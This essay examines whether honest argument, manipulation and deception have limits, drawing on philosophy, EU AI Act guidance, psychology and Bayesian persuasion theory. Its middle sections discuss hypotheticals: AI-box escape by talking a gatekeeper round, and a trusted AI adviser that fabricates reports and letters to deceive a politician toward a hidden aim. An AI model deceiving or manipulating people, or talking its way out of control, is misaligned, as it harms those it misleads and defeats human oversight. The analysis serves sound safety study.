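# Evidence-based argument and manipulation: whether each has a ceiling

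## Argument, manipulation and deception: what the terms mean and what a ceiling would be

Persuasion is the attempt to change what a person believes or does by influencing their mind, without physical force. It can rely on evidence the person can weigh, or on biases, fear, tiredness and lies. Philosophers and psychologists, and more recently researchers of artificial intelligence (AI), have tried to distinguish these kinds of persuasion. A separate question is whether each kind has a ceiling. Better arguments or tricks might keep increasing the effect without limit, or something in the listener or the evidence might limit it. The answer may differ between kinds, so the kinds need definitions first.

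Suppose a man wants his sister to stop taking a heart medicine. In one case, he shows her a real trial in which the drug caused more strokes than it prevented, and she reads it and stops. In a second, he shows her a trial he has made up, with a journal's logo at the top. In a third, he has no study. She has come home from hospital frightened and has not slept for two nights, and he tells her again and again that the pills are killing her until she agrees at four in the morning.

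Showing the real trial is rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving evidence or reasons that the person can weigh and reject. The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024) give four conditions for this. The persuader gets the other person to adopt an attitude, does so only by providing reasons for it, and intends the whole process; and the other person adopts the attitude because they recognise some of those reasons. Showing the forged trial is deception, which means causing a false belief through lies, faked evidence or misleading selection. The sleepless night is manipulation, which means influencing someone through a bias, an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, exhaustion or pressure, rather than through the merits of the case. If the drug is safe, the brother has, barring a fluke, no real trial to show, but the forgery and the sleepless night work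 as well as before.

### Accounts of manipulation, and a hard case

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts their proposals into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is a good test for all three. The danger is real, the smoker already knows about it, and the picture works by fear and adds no information. Noggle's survey treats such pictures as not obviously manipulative. A good definition should explain why, and still count guilt trips and nagging as manipulation.

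If bypassing reason means avoiding deliberation altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine, then the lung picture is not manipulation. But almost nothing else is either, since even a person who gives in to a guilt trip has deliberated. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) offered a more usable definition, in which manipulation is influence that its target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This excludes the lung picture, which is in plain sight, but it also excludes the brother's behavior, because he hides nothing. A looser definition that counts any non-rational influence would include the brother's behavior, but also the lung picture and wearing a good suit to an interview. "Reason" could be widened to include emotions that fit the situation, but deciding which emotions fit is more or less the original question.

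Noggle's 1996 trickery account holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short of those norms, for example through a false belief, attention to something irrelevant, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Whether the lung picture is manipulative then depends on the actual risk of smoking. Fear that matches that risk is not a fault, but equal fear of a trivial risk would be. That seems right, but it leaves a dispute about whose standard applies. A health official who frightens people because he sincerely overrates a danger does not manipulate them if the standard is what he believes (the view of Noggle in 1996 and of Claudia Mills), but does if the standard is the truth (Jason Hanna's view). A bigger problem is that manipulation by nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail requires neither a false belief nor an unfitting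 emotion. Michael Klenk, who in *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account, argues that it fails.

Pressure accounts start from those cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) described a doctor who makes clear that a patient's refusal of a drug will be upsetting. The patient remains unconvinced but agrees in order to keep the relationship good. They placed such cases between rational persuasion and coercion. A smoker who ignores the lung picture suffers nothing worse than an unpleasant sight, so these accounts do not count the picture as manipulation, but they do count the brother's night-time campaign. They do not cover misdirection without pressure, though most authors in this group claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, not that manipulation requires it.

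Joel Rudinow (1978) held that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers the cases but does not explain what they have in common. Noggle (2025) argues that both induce a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice, one that goes against the chooser's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists and that acts are manipulative by degrees. The dispute affects the question of ceilings in one respect, which is how to classify the effects of truthful fear appeals. They count as effects of manipulation if every emotional appeal is manipulative, but as effects of honest influence if manipulation requires trickery.

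### Deception and incentives

Many authors treat deception as a form of manipulation, as does *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The distinction matters for limits because deception doesn't need the flaw in the listener that manipulation relies on, only a claim the listener can't check. The sister gave in at four in the morning because she was exhausted, and she might have held out after a night's sleep. The forged trial could have worked even when she was at her best. Someone who reasons perfectly still gives a trial report the weight that such reports usually deserve, and the forger exploits this. Ringing the journal would help that person more than better logic. They can also allow in advance for the chance of forgery, which limits how far any one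 document should move them. They can calculate that limit using probability theory, but they can still be deceived.

Misleading selection is hard to classify. Suppose there are ten real trials, nine of them reassuring, and the brother shows his sister only the tenth. He hasn't lied, and she can discount what he shows her if she knows he is being selective. But if she thinks she is seeing all the trials, sound reasoning will lead her to a false conclusion. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

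The brother could also offer his sister £1,000 to stop, or threaten never to drive her to the hospital again. Neither bears on whether the drug is dangerous, and she may give in with her reasoning intact and her beliefs unchanged. Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Trade, bribes and threats all change a person's incentives. The persuader's money or power limits what they can achieve, so a large bribe that succeeds is no evidence of skill at persuasion. Some threats also involve manipulation or deception. "Stop, or I won't speak to you again" takes away an option and also plays on guilt, and a bluffed threat deceives the person about their incentives.

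### How AI researchers and EU law draw the line

Researchers of AI persuasion adopted these distinctions with some changes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed and colleagues, maps the mechanisms through which AI systems persuade and pairs them with countermeasures. Jones and Bergen use a similar taxonomy. They use "persuasion" broadly, for influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that the person can in principle resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which is open and relies on reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits vulnerabilities in decision-making. Requiring manipulation to be covert raises the earlier difficulty again, since the brother's pressure is open.

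Jones and Bergen's definition of deception doesn't require intent, because researchers dispute whether language models have intentions. By this definition, a chatbot that accidentally leaves a user with a false belief has deceived them. Jones and Bergen reserve "strategic deception" for systems whose tendency to deceive depends on rewards or instructions. Others use the words more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. A finding about "AI persuasion" can therefore cover honest argument alone or honest argument mixed with manipulation or deception. Jones and Bergen expect a mixture wherever an experimenter simply tells a person or a model to change someone's mind.

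The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, draws its line by harm as well as by method. In guidelines of February 2025 the European Commission breaks Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour: they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide as they otherwise would not have.
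- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed for the wider wording, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission now interprets the ban as covering techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a technique need not be covert. Human intent is not required either, since a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines also mention techniques that exploit "situational factors", which would seem to include a sleepless night. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.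 Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as to reason if the system's objectives are transparent, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), and the law firm Wiggin lists transparency among the factors that separate lawful persuasion from banned manipulation. A stop-smoking chatbot that showed the lung picture and explained why would probably be lawful, and it would do no significant harm anyway.

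The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and enforcement is due from 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In that May 2026 report, the Commission judged that the ban on manipulation already covers the most harmful "dark patterns" (interfaces that steer users against their own interest) and may cover some companion chatbots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but did not change the wording on manipulation. The guidelines are not binding; as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.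 None of these legal categories depends on how strongly a technique influences people, so a weak technique that ruins one person may be banned while a very effective one that does no significant harm is not.

### Two routes to a changed attitude

Psychologists often classify persuasion by how the listener processes the message. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, a message can change an attitude by a central route, where the listener thinks through the arguments, or by a peripheral route, where the listener relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Which route dominates depends on the listener's motivation and ability to think. In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, they had students listen to a case for a compulsory final examination. Students who believed it would start the next year responded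 mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed it was ten years off responded mainly to whether the source was an expert commission or a high-school class. According to the model, attitudes formed by the central route last longer and predict behaviour better. The two routes do not correspond to the moral distinction between legitimate argument and manipulation or deception, because trusting an expert is peripheral but often sensible, and a listener who thinks carefully about the evidence can still be persuaded by a forged trial.

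### What a ceiling could mean

A ceiling in principle is a limit that no persuader could pass, however intelligent, given stated assumptions about the listener. If *p*(*m*) is the probability that a listener gives a claim after message *m*, the ceiling is the lowest value that *p*(*m*) never exceeds across all the messages available to the persuader. A ceiling of 1 is trivial, because nobody can be more than certain, so the interesting question is whether the ceiling is below 1. The available messages depend on the kind of influence. An honest arguer can use only the evidence that exists, while a deceiver can add anything the listener cannot check. A manipulator can use whatever people respond to, whether or not it bears on the claim.

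A practical ceiling is the largest effect that known methods have reached under given conditions, and a new method can raise it. A ceiling in principle is a limit that no method could exceed. One sound measurement above a supposed ceiling in principle refutes the assumptions behind it, but many small effects show only that nobody in those studies had a stronger method. Superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion clearly stronger than the best human persuaders achieve in the same setting, would exceed a practical ceiling but could still fall well short of a ceiling in principle.

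It also matters whether the ceiling is on the average effect or on the effect on an individual. A method that takes one listener in a hundred from complete disbelief to complete belief, and has no effect on the other ninety-nine, moves the average by one point on a 100-point scale. A political campaign might not bother with a method like that, but a fraudster who used it on a million addresses would have ten thousand victims.

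People also don't always act on what they believe. The sister may throw the pills away while still half believing that they work, just to be allowed to sleep, or she may accept every word of the real trial and go on taking them out of habit. So a limit on how far someone's beliefs can be changed doesn't limit how far their actions can be, or the reverse. More time can help both the persuader and the listener. Over months, a persuader can learn what moves a particular person, and Noggle suggests that gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, may leave them more open to the next attempt. But the listener also has time to rest, check what they've been told and hear from other people.

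Experiments mostly report effects in one of two units. A percentage-point shift is the change in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Simon describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by around 10 points, and likens this to going from mildly opposing beer to feeling lukewarm about it. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift is a *d* of 0.4. With bell-shaped answers, the average person who received the message then agrees more than about 66% of the control group do, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. If the standard deviation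 is 10 points, the same shift is a *d* of 1. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so an apparent ceiling on persuasion can simply result from the scale stopping at 100.

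## What arguments about superhuman persuasion assume

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of advanced AI, lists six "superpowers" that an AI could use to take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter that lists them, an AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and steer what people do.

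Bostrom argues that an AI could gain a "social manipulation" superpower even if it started out without social skills. If it is good at AI research, it can improve itself until it has them, and it need not stop at the level of the best human. It can then get from people whatever it lacks, such as money, access or a way out of the computer. Despite the name, the argument doesn't depend on manipulation in the narrow sense, since support won with good reasons would serve the AI just as well.

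The argument for superhuman persuasion assumes that an AI could be usefully more persuasive than the best humans. A superpower in Bostrom's sense doesn't guarantee this, because it is defined only relative to other agents. Suppose the best human can move listeners by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and no possible persuader can move them by more than 12. An AI that managed 12 would beat every human and still leave most listeners' views largely unchanged. A ceiling that low wouldn't defeat Bostrom's wider case, though. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, the relevant premise is that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth under its control, including people. Hacking or new technology could supply those means even if people proved hard to persuade.

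### The AI-box games

Some people propose to make a dangerous AI safe by sealing it in a computer with a single text channel to a human gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thought that the AI would talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against people who said they couldn't be talked into this. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, by text chat, for at least two hours each. He offered to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could win. He won the first and lost the other two.

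Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game and says he followed them in both. They forbid the AI player to offer real money, make real threats or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. The AI player may use any other means, including ones that would usually be unethical in an argument. The AI player also controls the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has provided one, and within the story that is true. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when inspecting the AI's source code. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

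The players may reveal who won, but not what happened. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from reading the transcript and deciding that they would have held out. But the secrecy also hides which kind of influence worked. The gatekeepers may have heard a good argument, perhaps even that a win for the AI player would make the public take the danger seriously. They may have given in to guilt or tiredness after two hours, or believed something false about the imaginary AI that the rules gave them no way to check. Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody, had no special trick, and "just did it the hard way", which is consistent with all of these explanations. Other people have since played the game and published some transcripts, but gatekeepers who win seem more willing to publish than those who lose.

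Yudkowsky set out to test the claim "nothing you could say would make me do it", and one release is enough to refute a person who makes it. The games support little beyond that, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The first two gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a man and that they would lose at most $20 and some pride by letting him out, whereas someone guarding a real AI might fear for everyone's life. Even if the five players had been a random sample, three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. Both losses came after the stakes had risen, but by then the gatekeepers were also a different sort of people, more curious than convinced in Yudkowsky's view.

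### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Yudkowsky also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the games. When people can't think of anything that would convince them, he writes, their brains have searched for a way to be convinced and found none, but one may still exist. A mind that thinks faster and better would search further, so he concludes that it could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter discusses how an AI could threaten people while confined to a computer.

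The argument's premise is about being convinced, but its conclusion is about having one's mind "taken over." A person who can't imagine a convincing argument may just not have heard a good one, and a gatekeeper who acts on a strong new reason has changed their mind in the ordinary way. Taking over a mind requires manipulation, because it depends on a flaw that makes the person agree whether or not the reasons are good. The flaw must be strong enough to override a firm resolution, and text must be able to trigger it. The AI must also find the flaw without making thousands of failed attempts on the same person, who would notice.

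In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that last step. He discusses inputs that would make a target accept a request or even a whole ideology, and presumes they wouldn't work on humans. He thinks they might work on AIs because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something works.

### Persuasion tools and the shortage of time

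Kokotajlo expects methods that already work a little to improve gradually. Political campaigns test their messages on focus groups, and recommendation algorithms choose what people read. AI could improve both, and add chatbots that persuade people directly and "coaches" that follow a conversation and tell the user what to say next. He also lists drugs that make people suggestible. He argues that many persuasive strategies are too intricate for a human to refine, because no human talks to enough similar people. A system with records of millions of conversations could find the version that works. In his made-up example, the system flusters its target with a philosophical puzzle, makes sympathetic noises and changes the subject. A week later, half of such targets agree to what it wants, compared with a tenth if it had simply asked.

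Persuasion tools can work by manipulation or by argument. Flustering someone is manipulation. Feeds that select and slant the news deceive people who take them for a fair sample, and Kokotajlo thinks they are a much bigger problem than fake news and conspiracy theories. A machine that finds good arguments for whatever its user wants to prove would also be a persuasion tool, but it might be honest. Kokotajlo asks whether truth would win if every side had such tools, and the answer depends on how the tools mainly work. Truth might win if they mainly produced arguments, since the side that is right has better material, but that side would have no advantage if they mainly flustered people. Kokotajlo thinks a win for truth is possible but not probable.

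His argument does not assume a superhuman persuader. He expects defences to improve along with the tools and the overall shift to be modest, but he says a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, before ChatGPT, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that persuasion can work quickly. Our ancestors probably gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so it should be hard for a stranger to change someone's important actions in a short conversation. She points out that only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and that short political canvassing seems to have little effect.

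The evolutionary argument applies to brief contact with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and Barnes thinks personal persuasion is limited by how many hours people have for it. An AI could spend hours a day with everyone, so its total influence on society could be very large even if none of its conversations were more persuasive than one with a charismatic human.

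Barnes describes three systems, each of which counts as a success if it works about half the time:

- A persuader that people have been warned about. They know it may lie and can fake videos, they talk to it for as long as they like, and for the next few days they trust it more than any other source.
- A companion tailored to one person, who after some months has a bond with it. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.
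- An assistant that is right whenever its user can check, so that the user also relies on it where they can't.

She gave the first a 15% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave the other two 30% each, and calls the numbers "very made-up". At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice chats. But what people say at the end of a chat poorly predicts what they will believe or do later.

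The word "persuasion" means quite different things in this list. The evolutionary argument applies fully to the persuader that people have been warned about, because it would have to overcome their wariness. The argument barely applies to the assistant, because relying on a source that keeps being right is not a weakness.

### The trusted adviser

A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, bases its whole case on that kind of reliance and rejects the picture of a salesman working on a reluctant customer. A politician might, for example, have an AI adviser that is nearly always right. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. If the AI now tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her, she may believe it because of its record.

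Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the man is hardly at work. According to a think-tank report, his foreign policy advice has been consistently bad, and constituents write in to demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the letters. When she asks the AI for arguments against the charge, it gives her the weakest ones it can find.

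The AI earns the politician's trust honestly, by being right, and then uses that trust to deceive her. She makes no obvious mistake. It would be foolish to ignore an adviser with such a record, and the reports that agree with it look independent, although they all come from the same AI. So the argument requires deception, but it doesn't require the AI to be better at debate than a good human adviser. The AI must also be more useful than rival advisers and have a hidden aim. The essay assumes this aim, which could come from sabotaged training or from the AI seeking power. The lie must be one that the politician can't easily check, and the accused man, other AIs and anyone else who knows the truth must all fail to convince her.

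According to the essay, a rival AI could expose the lie, but only if it wants to and is in a position to. A politician could distrust every AI, but would then work more slowly than competitors who don't. Critics reply that politicians have always had human advisers who knew more than they did and were sometimes untrustworthy, and that democracies have survived. They expect the same of AI unless decision-makers defer to it so much that they no longer understand the choices they face.

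The essay predicts only that such an AI would get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a loyal adviser, not that it would convince anyone that 1+1=3. Few people can check an adviser's loyalty the way anyone can check a sum. Frequent lying would also be a poor strategy, since each exposed lie would make people less likely to believe the next one.

The essay doesn't separate evidence from the other reasons people would believe the AI. The AI's record of being right is evidence, but how often people hear a claim and how well it fits their identity mostly aren't. If repetition and identity were the main reasons, the argument would be about manipulation, and a more careful politician could resist it. If she believed the AI because of its record alone, being careful would help only if she could check something the AI hadn't influenced.

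### Honest deals

Another argument from 2026 involves no lies. The easiest way to get people to do something is to show them that it benefits them, which is easiest when it's true. Two people can make only a limited number of useful deals with each other, but someone who knows what everyone in a network wants can arrange many more. Financial market makers earn a margin this way, by buying shares from people who want to sell now and selling them later to people who want to buy.

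The model for this kind of persuader is Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate, as Robert Caro describes him in *Master of the Senate*. The post of Democratic leader carried almost no formal power, and its last two holders had lost their seats. Committee places went largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they cared little about. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable, got senators the ones they valued more, and gained influence in return. An AI could keep track of far more people and search far more combinations of trades. On this view, an AI could probably persuade at a superhuman level by honest means alone, and any manipulation would add to that.

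The argument for the lower bound is that a persuader free to lie can also tell the truth, which assumes that listeners take a true offer as seriously from it as from an honest persuader. Listeners who know that a persuader may be lying discount its true offers as well, so freedom to lie can leave it weaker than a persuader that everyone knows to be honest. A good reputation reduces the problem, which gives such an AI another reason to lie rarely or never.

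The argument also moves from persuasion to trade. When Johnson showed a senator that a swap would get him a better committee, that was rational persuasion, but it was very easy because the swap itself gave the senator a reason to agree. Changing people's options differs from changing their minds. An AI that was superhuman at changing options would be a superhuman broker, whose power would depend on its network and on having something to offer. An AI sealed in a box with one gatekeeper has no network, and nothing to offer except possibly its own expertise.

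Johnson made deals, but he also badgered, cajoled and threatened senators. Defenders of the market-making view answer that this showed senators which votes he cared about enough to reward or punish, and some of it surely did. But his threats were incentives, and wearing senators down was manipulation.

Public health is a harder case for the claim that persuasion works through people's interests. Governments have given people accurate information about diet and exercise for decades with modest results, while fad diets spread quickly. Defenders of the claim reply that many people prefer comfort today to health in thirty years, so the campaigns ask them to give up something they value more, whereas a fad diet offers a sense of control and belonging. That may well be right. But if people's interests are whatever they turn out to act on, the claim is close to true by definition. A manipulator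 who creates a craving and then satisfies it would also count as dealing honestly.

Even when every deal with an AI is honest, the result can be bad. Each person gains from their own trade with the AI, but all of them might still prefer that it had less power. Anyone who refused to trade would lose that gain, and almost everyone else would keep trading.

### Persuading people against their own interest

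In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that human limits rarely matter as much in real-world thinking as they do in chess, where computers far surpass people. They also think humans are already close to the best possible result in some tasks, such as forecasting elections and this kind of persuasion. Chance in the events themselves limits forecasting. Any similar limit on persuasion would have to come from something in the listener, such as a firm hold on their own interests, and the prediction depends on how firm that hold is.

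They added the qualifier about self-interest because many tests of AI persuasion require almost nothing of people. In one well-known evaluation of AI models, some participants were asked only whether they believed a claim after talking to the model, and others were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Success in such tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. For the same reason, a shift of 10 points in political attitudes wouldn't refute the prediction.

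Deception makes the qualifier ambiguous. The woman who gives up a safe heart medicine because of a forged trial acts against her interest while believing she is protecting it. If the prediction covers her, it also implies that AI will be no better than human fraudsters at making convincing forgeries, which has little to do with how firmly people hold on to their interests. If it excludes her, it also excludes the trusted adviser's case, since the politician who drops her loyal colleague thinks she is helping herself.

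### Ten words, and the great persuaders of the past

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way", he says. Most people probably share the intuition, and the example makes it as strong as possible because the message is very short, the act is extreme, and Caplan has no history with the speaker.

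Caplan thinks words work rather well over longer periods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that a psychologically normal person can hardly follow a very biased news source for long without picking up its views, even when they know about the bias. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which a school teaches nothing all day but true stories of wrongdoing by Jews. Every story would pass a fact-check, but the overall picture would still be false. So Caplan's remark about ten words is an objection only to manipulation by a short message, not to deception through selected facts over several years.

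A more detailed version of the sceptical case sorts persuaders into five levels. The first is worse than a decent salesman, and the second is about as good as one. The third matches the most charismatic leaders in history, and the fourth clearly exceeds them. The fifth is complete control, where the right sounds could make a person do anything their body is capable of. The sceptic who drew up this scale places an AI that is as persuasive as the great leaders, and can adapt its case to each of a very large number of people, in the lower half of the fourth level, and would be surprised by anything beyond that.

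One reason to doubt that AI persuasion could be superhuman is that intelligence can't make up for every handicap. A chess program that starts with too few pieces loses to an ordinary player, and an AI limited to 500 words is handicapped in a similar way. People also know that they are talking to a machine and can end the conversation. Much human influence depends on things that an AI confined to a computer lacks, such as money, status and companionship. Prisons offer further evidence, since prisoners talk to their guards every day but seldom persuade one to let them out. These points apply to an isolated AI talking to a wary listener. They are much weaker if the AI has money, an audience and a record of years of good advice.

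The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but it wasn't clear to him that anyone could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. He particularly doubted that a "super-cult" could attract people who normally have no inclination to join a cult.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that the burden of proof lies with whoever says that the most extreme case so far is the limit. Someone in ancient Athens might have thought that nothing could get colder than the coldest night there, and physicists established absolute zero only through careful experiments and theory. He added that Hubbard isn't the most extreme case, because people stop calling a movement a cult once it gets big enough. Hitler joined a party of about 55 members and ruled Germany fourteen years later. Muhammad began with his own family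 and led most of Arabia by the time he died.

Alexander's point about the burden of proof is good, but it doesn't settle how high the limit on persuasion is. The historical cases are evidence about persuasion only if persuasion produced the result. Hitler exploited economic collapse and a lost war, and later had a police state. Muhammad had an army. Rasputin's hold on the Russian royal couple depended on their son's illness and their belief that he could heal it. All of these careers combined argument, emotional appeal, incentives and force, so the cases can't show that any one of these methods was strong enough by itself. It may not matter to a power-seeking AI which method it uses, as long as it can find or recreate the circumstances.

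A related argument does not assume a persuader more gifted than any in history. Each gifted persuader succeeds with some people and fails with others. An AI that could imitate all of them and choose the right one for each listener would succeed with everyone who is open to at least one. It could also rehearse the conversation on a simulated listener beforehand, and it would never lose its temper. How much this adds depends on how many of the same people each persuader wins over. Twenty persuaders who each win over a different 3% of the population reach 60% in total. If they all win over the same gullible 3%, the combination still reaches only 3%, and nostalgebraist's disinclined people remain unpersuaded.

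| Argument | Kind of influence | What it needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's social manipulation superpower | Any kind | There is enough room above the best humans for the difference to matter |
| AI-box games | Unknown; the rules allow argument, manipulation and deception | Gatekeepers with much to lose would behave like players with little to lose |
| Undiscovered flaws in human minds | Manipulation | Strong flaws exist, text can trigger them, and an AI can find them without much trial on the target |
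| Kokotajlo's persuasion tools | Manipulation and misleading selection, with some honest argument | Data and fast feedback improve the tools faster than people's defences |
| Barnes's companion | Personal attachment, honest or not | People give an AI the time and closeness they give a partner |
| Trusted adviser, including Barnes's assistant | Deception that uses honestly earned trust | The listener can't check the lie, and nobody who can check it gets through |
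| Market making | Honest argument together with trade | Many good deals remain unmade, and people believe the AI's offers |
| Caplan's ten words | Denies manipulation by a short message | Extreme acts depend on much more than the wording of a message |
| Five levels of persuader | Doubts manipulation beyond a personalised great leader | The AI stays short of money, audience and trust |
| Nostalgebraist on super-cults | Doubts a mixture of all kinds | The best cult leaders were close to the limit, and most people are out of reach |
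| Alexander's reply, and the combined persuader | A mixture of all kinds, including force in the historical cases | Skill mattered more than circumstances, and different persuaders reach different people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction | Denies superhuman manipulation, and perhaps deception | People hold on to their own interests firmly enough that trained humans are already near the limit |

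## Theory: how far evidence can move a reasoning listener

Several of the arguments for superhuman persuasion rely on evidence, whether honest or faked. Probability theory gives exact limits on what evidence can do to one kind of listener, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows how the persuader chooses what to show her. Her prior is the probability she gives a claim before hearing the evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds, where a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99:

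posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A listener who gives a claim a 1% probability and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 ends at 50%. A ratio of 1 leaves her probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### How often a persuader can succeed

Suppose the listener starts at 1% and will act on the claim once she reaches 50%. Before she sees anything, she can list every item *e* that the persuader might show her, including silence. The probability of *e*, multiplied by her posterior after *e*, is the probability that *e* appears and the claim is true. Adding these up over every possible *e* gives the probability that the claim is true, which is her prior:

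Σ P(*e*) × P(claim | *e*) = Σ P(claim and *e*) = P(claim)

A reasoning listener's average posterior, taken over the evidence she might see, must equal her prior, so any evidence that would raise her belief has to be balanced by other possible evidence that would lower it. Suppose her prior is 1% and she acts if her belief reaches 50%. If she reaches 50% or more with probability *q*, those cases alone add at least *q* × 50% to the average, and the other cases can't reduce it. The average is 1%, so *q* is at most 2%. In general, the probability that she reaches her threshold for acting is at most her prior divided by that threshold.

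A persuader can reach this limit with a test that is positive whenever the claim is true and in 1 of every 99 cases where the claim is false. Out of 10,000 cases, the claim is true in 100 and false in 9,900. The test is positive in all 100 true cases and in 100 of the false ones, so the listener acts in 200 cases, or 2% of the total, and is wrong in half of them.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who believes 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead her to convict 30% of them. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60%, even though she knows how the investigation was designed. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same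 as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

This prosecutor has to choose the investigation in advance and report its result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication, including hiding results or lying, would persuade the listener more often, as long as she understands the prosecutor's strategy. A more intelligent prosecutor would do no better, because the limit depends only on the listener's prior and threshold. But the 2% is the listener's own estimate. If 30% of the claims she considers 1% likely are true, good evidence will rightly persuade her much more often than she expects.

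### False claims

A related limit applies to false claims and doesn't depend on the prior. Take all the evidence with a likelihood ratio of *k* or more. By definition, each such item is at least *k* times less probable if the claim is false than if it is true:

P(*e* | false) ≤ P(*e* | true) / *k*

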